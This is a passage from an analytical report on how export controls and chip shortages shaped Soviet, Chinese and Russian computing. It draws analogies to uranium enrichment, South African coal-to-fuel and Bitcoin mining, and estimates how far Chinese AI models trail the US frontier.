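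The forum article dates Moscow's decision to copy IBM's design to 1966, while Monoskop dates it to 1968 and adds that the KGB helped. The dates may differ because the project, called Ryad, took shape over several years. According to a CIA study, the Soviet Union announced it in 1967 and brought in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland in 1969. It apparently settled on the IBM pattern only then, although work on some models must have started earlier. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* recounts the political and personal struggles behind the project, which Lebedev opposed.

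Copying increased both production and compatibility. Factories in the Soviet bloc built more than 15,000 machines of the new family, about 40 times the number of BESM-6 machines. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* credits the change with introducing common standards for punched cards, tapes and disks. Many earlier Soviet machines had differed from Western practice and international standards. Some engineers warned that the new rules would complicate production and raise prices, but the essay maintains that experience proved the approach right.

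Copying could not close the gap in speed, because a copier can start only when the original is on sale. IBM announced System/360 in 1964, and the first Ryad computers reached customers in the early 1970s. The American magazine Time compared the fastest Ryad design with a Cyber 76 in the 1970s. The other speeds in this table are commonly quoted peaks:

| Soviet machine | Million operations a second | Fast American machine of the time | Million operations a second | Soviet lag |
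|---|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6, 1968 | 1 | CDC 6600 | 3 | about 7 years |
| Fastest Ryad design, 1970s | 1.5 | Cyber 76 | 12 | 10 years or more |
| Elbrus-2, mid-1980s | 125 | Cray-2 | 1,900 | about 9 years |

The lag is the time between a Soviet machine and the first American machine to reach its speed. The speed figures count different kinds of operation, so the ratios are rough. Time magazine put the general gap at 10 to 20 times, though its two examples differed only eightfold.

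Soviet computer designers depended on the same factories for their chips, whether they copied a machine or designed their own. The Elbrus-2 was an original Soviet design, yet a Cray-2 was about 15 times as fast. The forum article blames the decision to copy for stifling Soviet innovation, and the gap did widen after that decision.

### Copying chips

Those factories cloned American chips too. By the late 1970s they were making a version of Intel's 8080 processor, released in 1974, and by the mid-1980s a version of the 8086, released in 1978, so the delay grew from about four years to about seven. An engineer can photograph a chip's layers under a microscope and redraw the circuits, but the photographs don't show how pure the chemicals were, how clean the factory was or how accurately the machines lined up each layer. Soviet factories struggled with all three.

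The yield formula for Huawei's dies shows why this got worse over time. The 8080 measured about 20 square millimetres and the 8086 about 33. The defect rates below are illustrative:

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield, 8080-sized chip | Yield, 8086-sized chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% |
| 5 | 37% | 19% |

The dirtier factory's yield is less than half the cleaner factory's on the first design and about a quarter on the next. Engineers could reverse-engineer each new generation of chips, but mass-producing them became harder.

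The Ryads were copies of Western computers, and they were useful because they ran the same kind of programs. After the Soviet Union collapsed and its customers could buy Western computers, that compatibility made the Ryads easy to replace.

### China's supercomputers after 2015

In 2015 the US Commerce Department blocked Intel from supplying processors for Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that was then the world's fastest. American officials believed its operators used their supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. The machine already held tens of thousands of Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, and its builders had planned to upgrade it with newer ones.

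The Top500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a test called Linpack, measured in petaflops (a thousand trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers). Tianhe-2 scored 33.9 petaflops on 17.8 megawatts. Its designers, at China's National University of Defense Technology, replaced its Intel Xeon Phi accelerators with their own, the Matrix-2000, and kept Intel's ordinary processors. In 2018 the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, scored 61.4 petaflops on 18.5 megawatts. The export block delayed the project by about three years, but the domestic chip still raised the work done per watt by about 70%.

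By then another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, had overtaken it, taking first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops, 2.75 times Tianhe-2's score. Jack Dongarra, one of the editors of the list, told SC16 (2016), a supercomputing conference, that TaihuLight reached 74% of its theoretical peak, compared with 62% for Tianhe-2. Fu (2016) describes it as the first Chinese machine to lead the ranking entirely on home-grown processors. The Shanghai High Performance IC Design Center designed them, according to DatacenterDynamics' *China's Sunway TaihuLight named world's most powerful computer, uses homegrown tech*. They reportedly used a 28-nanometre process, when Nvidia's best chips had moved to 16.

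TaihuLight's 40,960 processors drew 15.3 megawatts, and the machine did about 6 billion operations per second per watt, three times as many as Tianhe-2. Its designers saved power partly by using DDR3, an older and slower kind of memory, and by giving each core only a small memory of its own, according to Courtland (2016).

Slow memory has little effect on a Linpack score, because the test multiplies dense tables of numbers and a processor can use each number it fetches many times. Dongarra and Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories had devised a second test, HPCG, which emphasizes moving data, as The Next Platform explains. On HPCG, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3% of its peak. Japan's K computer, five years older and with less than a tenth of TaihuLight's peak speed, reached about 0.55 petaflops, or 4.9% of its peak. Dongarra told Courtland that the Chinese processor was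 "very weak in terms of data movement". Scientists still found work that suited it, and three projects designed for TaihuLight were finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

### Training a 174-trillion-parameter model on Sunway

By 2021 Chinese researchers were publishing results from a successor to TaihuLight. Its builders did not enter it in the Top500, and outsiders know it mainly from scientific papers, which give slightly different sizes for it. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) used 107,520 of its processors to simulate a quantum computer. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) puts the whole machine at 102,400. Either number implies a peak of at least about 1.4 exaflops (1,400 petaflops), higher than that of any machine on the 2021 list.

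Each processor peaks at 55 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about an eighteenth of an H100's speed, and has 96 gigabytes of ordinary memory that delivers 307 gigabytes a second. In 2022 Ma, He and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, used the machine to train very large AI models. Their system, BaGuaLu, ran on about 96,000 processors with more than 37 million cores in total. They reported a speed of just over an exaflop in mixed precision on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and said the system could train one with 174 trillion.

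The parameter count is less impressive than it looks, because these were mixture-of-experts models. The speed is a better measure:

16-bit peak = 96,000 × 55.3 trillion ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

utilisation = 1.0 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 5.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 19%

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s did about 0.7 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second when they trained V3. The Sunway machine had reached a speed about 40% higher more than two years before V3 came out. If it had sustained that speed, it could have done the arithmetic for V3's pre-training in 38 days.

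Slow memory was not the main obstacle. Sunway's memory delivers about 0.0056 bytes for each 16-bit operation the processor can perform, slightly more than the H200's 0.0048. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices, so it resembles Linpack more than HPCG. That is why a descendant of a design that reached only 0.3% of its peak on HPCG could reach 19% of its own peak in AI training.

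Several other things help to explain why few leading models followed BaGuaLu:

- The machine needs 47 times as many processors as DeepSeek used. If each failed once in five years on average, one would fail every 27 minutes.
- Processors can exchange data at full speed only in groups of 256, and each group shares links to the rest of the machine with less than a fifth of that capacity. Sending tokens to experts all over the machine puts a heavy load on those links.
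- Programmers had to write for an unusual processor with its own tools, while most AI developers worked with Nvidia's CUDA.
- Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, and nobody could order a second Sunway. It was also a state machine that many scientists shared.

The Tsinghua group's next step fits this explanation. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *BaGuaLu-2* that they trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs from a vendor they don't name. Each GPU can perform 480 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 64 gigabytes of HBM. Together they sustained 2 exaflops at 35% utilisation, twice BaGuaLu's speed on about an eighth as many chips.

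Zhai and colleagues addressed a memory problem that can arise in any large mixture-of-experts training run. In 2.9% of steps, so many tokens went to the same experts that some chips received up to 2.6 times their normal share, which could overflow their memory. In a test on 512 GPUs with no spare memory, each overflow crashed the run, and restarting took 284 seconds, about 16 times as long as a normal step. Reserving enough memory for the worst case prevented the crashes but cut utilisation from 30% to 24.6%. Their software decides for each batch how many intermediate results to recalculate, compress or move to the server's main memory. This made training 13% to 14% faster on average than two existing systems. They measured training speed and stability, not the quality of a finished model.

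### LineShine

The United States widened its restrictions in 2021, when it blacklisted Sunway's chip designers and several of China's national supercomputing centres, including the one in Shenzhen. Dongarra (2026) writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that the Shenzhen centre now has a machine, LineShine, with a Linpack score of 2.2 exaflops. That is 21% above the 1.8 exaflops of El Capitan, the fastest American machine in his comparison.

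LineShine contains about 45,000 custom Chinese processors with 304 cores each. Unlike Sunway's processors, they use the common Arm instruction set, and the system's libraries work with PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which helps with the old problem of slow memory access. On the HPCG benchmark, LineShine reaches about 0.8% of its peak performance, slightly better than El Capitan's 0.6%.

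It draws about 42 megawatts during the Linpack test and does 52 billion operations per second per watt. El Capitan does 50 billion by the power figure Dongarra uses, or about 60 billion by the Top500 list's figure. The Chinese machine's efficiency is remarkable for a centre that can't buy American processors. But neither the chips' maker nor the manufacturing process is public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the efficiency comes from Chinese factories.

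LineShine provides little AI computing. Its 16-bit peak of 11 exaflops equals about 11,000 H100s, or 1% of Colossus 2, the Nvidia cluster in Memphis. It also needs 3.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent of peak performance, 4.5 times as much as Colossus 2, partly because its designers devoted chip area to the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists need and AI mostly doesn't.

### Russia since 2022

Russia had its own processor designs when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but no factory that could make them. TSMC had made the Elbrus chips and the Arm-based Baikal chips, but it stopped supplying Russian customers soon after the invasion. Baikal's designers then tried to have chips packaged in Russia, and more than half of one batch was reportedly defective. Both lines are general-purpose processors, so they would not have replaced Nvidia's AI chips even if TSMC had kept supplying them.

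Russian chipmaking is far behind China's. Its most advanced goal is a 65-nanometre process by 2030, about 25 years after the leading factories got there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Nvidia's GTX 280, a graphics card from 2008, shows what such a process can do. It performed up to 0.93 trillion 32-bit operations a second on 236 watts. Suppose a modern design on the same process did twice as many on 16-bit numbers:

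chips to match one H100 = 990 ÷ 1.86 ≈ 530

power = 530 × 236 watts ≈ 125 kilowatts

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.4 kilowatts. A better design would narrow the gap, but by far less than a factor of ninety.

Sber, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat models, bought 41.9% of Element, the country's biggest electronics producer, for 27 billion roubles ($356 million) in January 2026. Element makes roughly half of Russia's microelectronics, mostly for defence and industry. Sber therefore runs its AI on stockpiled Western chips, some Chinese chips and some Russian hardware that isn't competitive for leading models, Tom's Hardware reports. Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* that the supercomputers Russian companies use for training date from before the war.

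In the Top500 list of November 2021, three machines belonging to Yandex, Russia's main search company, held about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, and Sber's largest held about 800. Together they had about as much computing power as 1,400 H100s. The November 2026 rule on remote access treats anything above the equivalent of about 760 H100s as a significant amount for a single customer.

Even so, Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, reports that it has 708 billion parameters, of which each token activates 41 billion, and 256 experts plus a shared one. DeepSeek's V3 has nearly the same shape. Sber has published only its own benchmark scores. If it pre-trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as V3, the formula for V3 gives:

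operations = 6 × 41 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

time on 800 A100s at 35% utilisation ≈ 490 days

Sixteen months of training is too long for a model that competes with annual releases, so Sber must have used many more chips than its listed machine holds, trained on much less text or built on an earlier model. Yandex said it built its 2025 model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, on an open model from Alibaba, which saved most of the pre-training.

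GigaChat 4 is also hard to serve. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 708 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine 80-gigabyte A100s before it stores any user's KV cache. Sber released a 37-billion-parameter version for users who can't afford that many GPUs.

Russian companies have looked for chips in China with little success so far. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) reports that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in Beijing in May that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese processors, but he didn't say which. The article's source describes the talks as inconclusive. Huawei had little reason to hurry, because ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth of its 950PR chips. In November, the Russian trade site CNews still described a "microchip famine" in *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026), which compares Chinese alternatives to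 Nvidia.

Russia's other option is to compute abroad. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree. Kazakhstan's president has said Sber and Yandex are welcome in his country. The financial group Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers there with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, the full order would be about 6,000 H100e, four times the capacity of the four Russian machines on the 2021 list. Bryanski doesn't report that Freedom Holding has promised any of it to Russian customers. The November rule also covers Russia because it is under a US arms embargo. Neither Sber nor Yandex has said whether it will move work abroad.

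### Why the outcomes differed

| | Soviet Union | Chinese supercomputing since 2015 | Russia since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home market | Government offices and factories across the Soviet bloc | A few state computing centres | A few large companies |
| Chipmaking tools | Mostly domestic, some smuggled | Foreign DUV scanners | Old domestic factories |
| Software | IBM's programs ran on the copies | Written for each machine; Arm on LineShine | Nvidia's, on ageing chips |
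| Goal | Thousands of ordinary computers | One record-breaking machine at a time | Keeping services and models going |

Building one record-breaking supercomputer is much easier than mass-producing chips. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors. If each wafer held 100 and only a quarter worked, a factory could make them all from about 1,640 wafers, or five days' output at 10,000 wafers a month. A state that wants the machine badly enough can accept almost any yield. Huawei expects to ship about 37 times as many chips in 2026 as TaihuLight used, and its customers will want more the year after, so yields and memory supply limit it in a way they never limited Sunway. China's supercomputing record is therefore good evidence that its engineers can design competitive processors, but not that its factories can make enough of them.

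Whether chipmakers can pay for better factories depends on the size of their home market. ByteDance's order for one type of Huawei chip was worth about 16 times what Sber paid for its share of Element. The Soviet bloc had plenty of customers, but its ministries allocated computers by plan, and a factory with poor yields had no rival that could take its business. Chinese chip designers sell to companies that would quickly switch to Nvidia if the US and Chinese governments let them.

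Soviet chipmaking tools were scarce and mostly poor, and Russia inherited them. China's foundries bought the best DUV scanners before export controls took effect, which is why they can make chips at 7 nanometres while Russia hopes to reach 65.

Software was a reason to copy foreign designs. By copying IBM, the Soviet Union gained programs at once, but its designs were tied to what IBM had sold several years earlier. The Sunway designers used their own design and built a faster machine than any American one at the time, but they had to write much of its software themselves, and few AI developers adopted their platform. Huawei has also chosen its own design, so it can start on the next Ascend without waiting for Nvidia's next chip, but its customers have to rewrite their operators for CANN.

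## When has cheap energy made up for inferior technology?

China's supercomputer centres and Russia's AI companies were short of machines, not electricity. Several other industries have used plentiful energy to keep an inefficient process running, as Huawei's customers now do with Ascend chips. The United States used such a process to enrich uranium for almost 70 years, South Africa still makes petrol from coal, and Bitcoin miners run old machines wherever electricity is cheap enough. Cheap energy alone doesn't explain how long any of these processes have lasted.

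### Calutrons

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight.

During the Second World War, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used cheap energy to make up for inferior technology. Its machines, called calutrons, fired electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms slightly more. On a curve with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two beams landed about 15 millimetres apart, in separate pockets. The method got a late start, as no one recommended serious funding for its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, until December 1941, when a government committee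 proposed $400,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant*.

Reed calculates in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that the calutrons used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, about 100 times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. He found that Oak Ridge took about 0.9% of American electricity generation at its wartime peak. Histories often give the figure as one-seventh, which probably referred to the capacity of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company.

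At an assumed price of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the calutrons' electricity would have cost $16 million, less than 1% of the roughly $2 billion cost of the whole bomb project. To save time, the project's managers ran several wasteful methods together. One plant enriched uranium a little and passed it to the next, and the calutrons finished the job, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*. Y-12, the calutron plant, shut down promptly when the war ended.

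A government that wanted one AI model at any price could do the same. But Y-12 only needed to make enough uranium for a few bombs, while an AI developer has to serve users every day and train a new model within a year or so.

### Gaseous diffusion

After the war the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. A plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumps it against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move a little faster and pass through slightly more often. The best possible gain in one pass depends on the weights of the two molecules, 352 and 349:

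gain per stage = √(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Each stage therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Reaching 4% from natural uranium means multiplying that ratio by 5.8, and reaching 90% means multiplying it by about 1,260:

stages for 4% ≥ ln(5.8) ÷ ln(1.0043) ≈ 410

stages for 90% ≥ ln(1,260) ÷ ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,670

Real plants need many more stages, and compressors have to push the gas through each one. This takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), the industry's measure of enrichment, according to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*. A centrifuge, which spins the gas so that heavier molecules move outwards, needs about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. By the early 1970s the American diffusion plants required 6,000 megawatts at full capacity. The plant at Paducah, Kentucky, used about 3,000 megawatts,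 according to EBSCO's *Kentucky's uranium enrichment facility*.

Uranium enrichers could tolerate a fiftyfold energy penalty partly because enriched uranium was worth so much more than the electricity used to make it. The French diffusion plant at Tricastin could fuel 90 large reactors and used the output of three or four of them, or only 3% to 4% of the power its fuel produced. Diffusion also had no cheaper rival at first. Diffusion plants made virtually all the enriched uranium in the non-communist world until the 1970s, and their first customer was the American weapons programme.

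The plants survived for decades after centrifuges became available because their owners had already paid for them. An owner gains from switching only if the electricity saved is worth more than the new plant. If a centrifuge plant costs $60 in capital for each SWU it produces over its life, an illustrative figure, then:

electricity saved = 2,500 − 50 = 2,450 kilowatt-hours per SWU

price at which switching pays = $60 ÷ 2,450 ≈ 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour

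Below that price, the old plant is cheaper. A power-limited company deciding whether to replace its H100s faces a similar calculation, except that its main gain would be more computing from the same power connection.

Paducah, the world's last diffusion plant, closed in 2013. By then industrial power rates in the region were rising, according to the Times Free Press' *TVA suffers blow, loses biggest customer*. At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would have cost $100 per SWU for diffusion, compared with $2 for a centrifuge. Demand was also falling because utilities had scrapped plans for new reactors, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group. Centrifuge operators added to the surplus of enrichment because they prefer to keep their machines spinning when orders fall.

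The United States had no centrifuge plant of its own ready to replace the Paducah enrichment plant. The plant's operator had only a pilot project, so it planned to fill its contracts from stocks and purchases from Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed*. A company has less reason to finish a new process while the old one still covers its costs.

A buyer of enriched uranium can't tell which process made it, just as a correct multiplication is the same on an Ascend as on a Blackwell chip. But enriched uranium from the 1950s works as well today as it did then, while few people would pay to use an AI model from 2023. The American government could also build as much diffusion capacity as it wanted, and the Paducah plant took about two years and $800 million.

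### Petrol from coal in South Africa

South Africa had no oil but plenty of coal, so in 1950 its government founded Sasol to make petrol from coal by the Fischer–Tropsch process, which German chemists had invented in the 1920s. The process heats coal with steam and oxygen to make a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then passes the gas over a catalyst that joins the molecules into liquid fuel. It loses much of the coal's energy as heat, and refining crude oil avoids most of that loss.

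Sasol's managers expected the plant to need protection. The company's first managing director, Etienne Rousseau, told colleagues to "think in terms of artificial economics and Government protection" (Sparks, 2016, *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'*). The first plant opened in the mid-1950s and had severe technical problems until the end of the decade. The state covered the losses with a levy on motorists and tariffs on imported fuel, and it required foreign oil companies to sell Sasol's petrol at their stations.

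Cheap coal mattered to Sasol at the beginning, when mining companies paid Black workers very little. From the early 1970s mine labour costs rose by as much as 60%, yet Sasol expanded. Sparks concludes that Sasol's survival depended on state support and on the company's move into more valuable chemicals.

The company's expansion depended on the price of oil. In 1960 it shelved its plans for more coal-based petrol because crude was cheap, and Rousseau advised the government to stockpile imported oil instead. After the price jumped in 1973, the government ordered a second plant, and after the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut off South Africa's main supplier, it ordered a third, an exact copy of the second. Both were running by 1982. To make room for the new plants' output, the foreign companies agreed to mothball 30% of their refining capacity in return for compensation. The government paid refiners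 an estimated 3.5 billion rand ($960 million) between 1985 and 1994, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

Coal supplied roughly 30% of South Africa's petrol. In the mid-1990s, synthetic plants made 195,000 of the 450,000 barrels of liquid fuel the country used each day, or 43%, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role*. The 195,000 barrels include fuel that the state company Mossgas made from natural gas.

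When other countries lifted their sanctions, Sasol needed more protection, because imports were now easy to get. The government introduced a subsidy that began whenever crude fell below $23 a barrel, a threshold it later lowered to $18. If crude had fallen to $15 and the subsidy had covered the whole gap to $23:

subsidy = $8 × 195,000 barrels × 365 days ≈ $570 million a year

The Oil & Gas Journal's *S. Africa to cut price protection for synfuel* (1995) reported that even a gradual reduction of this protection would cost Sasol 3.4 billion rand ($930 million) between January 1996 and mid-2000. Some support remained, and IISD's *South Africans Are Paying for Pollution at the Pump* estimates that 5 rand of every 100 that drivers spend on synthetic fuel subsidises Sasol. It still puts the fuel at about 30% of petrol sales, but Daily Investor reported an economist's podcast remarks that the industry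 has virtually disappeared and now supplies only a fraction of what it once did.

Sasol is the closest of these cases to Chinese chipmaking. Beijing is protecting domestic chips from better imports, which keeps Huawei's customers from leaving, just as South Africa's protection kept motorists buying petrol made from coal. However, drivers lose no performance by using Sasol's petrol, while a developer that moves to Ascend has to rewrite software and accept slower chips.

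Rising oil prices also rescued Sasol twice. Crude can triple in price within months, which makes a plant that turns coal into fuel more competitive even if the plant hasn't improved. Huawei is unlikely to get similar help, because the price of a given amount of AI computing tends to fall as new chips arrive.

### Old Bitcoin machines

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the winner receives new coins. A machine can only find the number by guessing, so its chance of winning depends on its share of all the guesses made worldwide. The network makes the test harder as guessing speeds up, which keeps the flow of new coins roughly constant.

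Miners measure speed in terahashes (trillions of guesses) a second and efficiency in joules per terahash. Hashprice is the income that a petahash a second (1,000 terahashes a second) earns in a day. A group of machines with that speed draws one kilowatt for each joule it uses per terahash, so:

break-even electricity price = hashprice ÷ (24 × joules per terahash)

The newest machine, the Antminer S23 Hydro, needs 9.5 joules per terahash, according to Million Miner (2026), a vendor. Million Miner puts the S19 family, which dates from the early 2020s, at 21 to 30. This table applies the formula to hashprices from Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026), in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, and from CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained*:

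| Date in 2026 | Hashprice | Oldest S19 (30 joules) | Best S19 (21 joules) | S23 Hydro (9.5 joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of August | $31.63 | 4.4 cents | 6.3 cents | 13.9 cents |
| End of August | $39.33 | 5.5 cents | 7.8 cents | 17.3 cents |
| 30 November | $25.70 | 3.6 cents | 5.1 cents | 11.3 cents |

The formula agrees with published cases. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Dips as Difficulty Tops 100 Trillion for First Time* (2024), an S19 Pro lost money above about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in November 2024, when hashprice had fallen to around $45 or a little less. In June 2026, Hashrate Index showed a similar machine earning $2.91 a day and using $4.40 of electricity.

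At the November hashprice, a Bitcoin miner who pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour must switch off the oldest S19s, while an S23 would earn $14.30 a day per petahash after electricity. A miner who pays 2 cents still makes $11.30 with the S19 and would make $21.10 with the S23, so upgrading adds only $9.80. Cheaper power therefore reduces the gain from upgrading, and a second-hand S19 costs far less than an S23.

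Old machines therefore move to places with very cheap electricity. An estimated 600,000 S19s were leaving the United States in March 2024, mostly for Africa and South America (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). One dealer had resold American machines to miners in Ethiopia, Tanzania, Paraguay and Uruguay. Chinese miners, whom Beijing had driven out in 2021, had already set up containers of machines near substations linked to Ethiopia's new Nile dam (TechCentral, 2024).

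Cheap power only delays the point when less efficient Bitcoin mining machines become unprofitable. The network pays out the same number of coins however many machines are running, so each efficient machine that joins reduces the income of all the others. The break-even electricity price of an S19 XP, one of the best S19s, fell from about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour to 7.7 in the year to December 2025, according to the investment firm VanEck (2025). By November 2026 it was about 5 cents, partly because the Bitcoin price had fallen. The network's total computing speed was by then 8% lower than a year earlier because miners had unplugged machines, according to Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Hammered Again as Price Rout Squeezes Margins*.

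AI chips also lose earning power as rivals install better ones, but electricity is a miner's biggest expense and a small part of an AI site's cost. The Blackwell site in the Carnegie model earns about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour. Horinger's Ascend chips use 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, compared with 0.85 in Colossus 2, so at the same price for computing they would earn:

income = $2.70 × 0.85 ÷ 2.1 ≈ $1.10 per kilowatt-hour

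Chinese companies charge much less for AI services, but even at a tenth of that price Horinger would earn 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what power costs in western China. Old AI chips can therefore stay in use almost anywhere with spare grid capacity.

Some large mining companies are converting their sites to AI, which earns more from the same power. AI data centres make about $1.5 million in annual profit per megawatt, compared with about $0.5 million for mining, according to estimates by the investment firm CoinShares in Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. Core Scientific paid $41.9 million to cancel an order for some of the most efficient mining chips ever made because it was converting its sites to other work. Smaller miners with cheaper power are buying some of the displaced machines, though it is unclear how many, according to Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar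 bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026).

Mining machines are also easier to relocate than AI clusters. Each one works independently and needs very little network bandwidth, so a container of them can run beside any substation. Old AI chips can be used this way only for models small enough to fit on one server.

### Where the analogy fails

Electricity can replace better technology only if a country can build enough of the inferior machines. Suppose China wanted to match the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026, using chips as efficient as Horinger's at a PUE of 1.25:

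power = 23 million × 2.1 kilowatts × 1.25 ≈ 60 gigawatts

electricity = 60 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 530 billion kilowatt-hours a year

That is 5% of what China generated in 2025, a large amount, though the country could probably supply it within a few years. But Huawei would have to make 26 times as many chips as Epoch AI expects. When South Africa needed a third coal plant, it could immediately order a copy of its second. Chinese factories, by contrast, can't increase chip output just by copying existing plants until they have more high-bandwidth memory and better yields.

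Leading AI chips are also improving much faster than the rival technologies in the other industries did. Centrifuges gradually became cheaper while diffusion plants kept selling the same product, and oil refineries changed little during Sasol's first decades. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. Matching that one year's chips at Horinger's efficiency would take about 2.3 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, or 22% of China's 2025 generation. Even a country with plenty of electricity would run short if it relied on power alone to keep up.

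## How far behind the frontier do constrained developers fall?

Chinese AI developers trail American ones by less than their shortage of chips would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. American developers lead even though some wait years for grid connections. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. It is unclear how much of China's delay comes from the export controls.

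### How evaluators measure the gap

A gap in months is how long ago the best American models were only as good as the best Chinese model is now. Measuring it requires a single scale for models released at different times. Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining many test scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking.

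| Evaluator | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier, average since 2023 | 7 (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, all subjects | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | under 7 |

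CAISI's method comes from exam marking. It treats models as students and test tasks as questions, then finds the ability scores and difficulty scores that best explain who solved what:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4-Pro's ability score is 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. V4-Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

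### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results. Two of CAISI's nine tests were not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on their questions. In one of them, PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another language. V4-Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. On three public mathematics contests, all three models scored between 92% and 100%, so those contests show almost no gap.

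Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI belongs to the same department that writes the export rules, so outside confirmation of its results is useful. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks, the same gap CAISI measured in its own hacking tests.

The gap is larger on long tasks. On one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

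The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. It is four months behind the American model just above it and eight months behind the one just below. A straight line drawn through the American scores reaches 105 in March, which makes the gap six months. scaling01 prefers the line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* because companies release models at irregular intervals.

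The gap can look different in points than in months. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's index since January. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would equal nearly seven months, but the measured lag is four. The American frontier probably rose faster than its trend in early 2026, opening a large lead in points within a few months.

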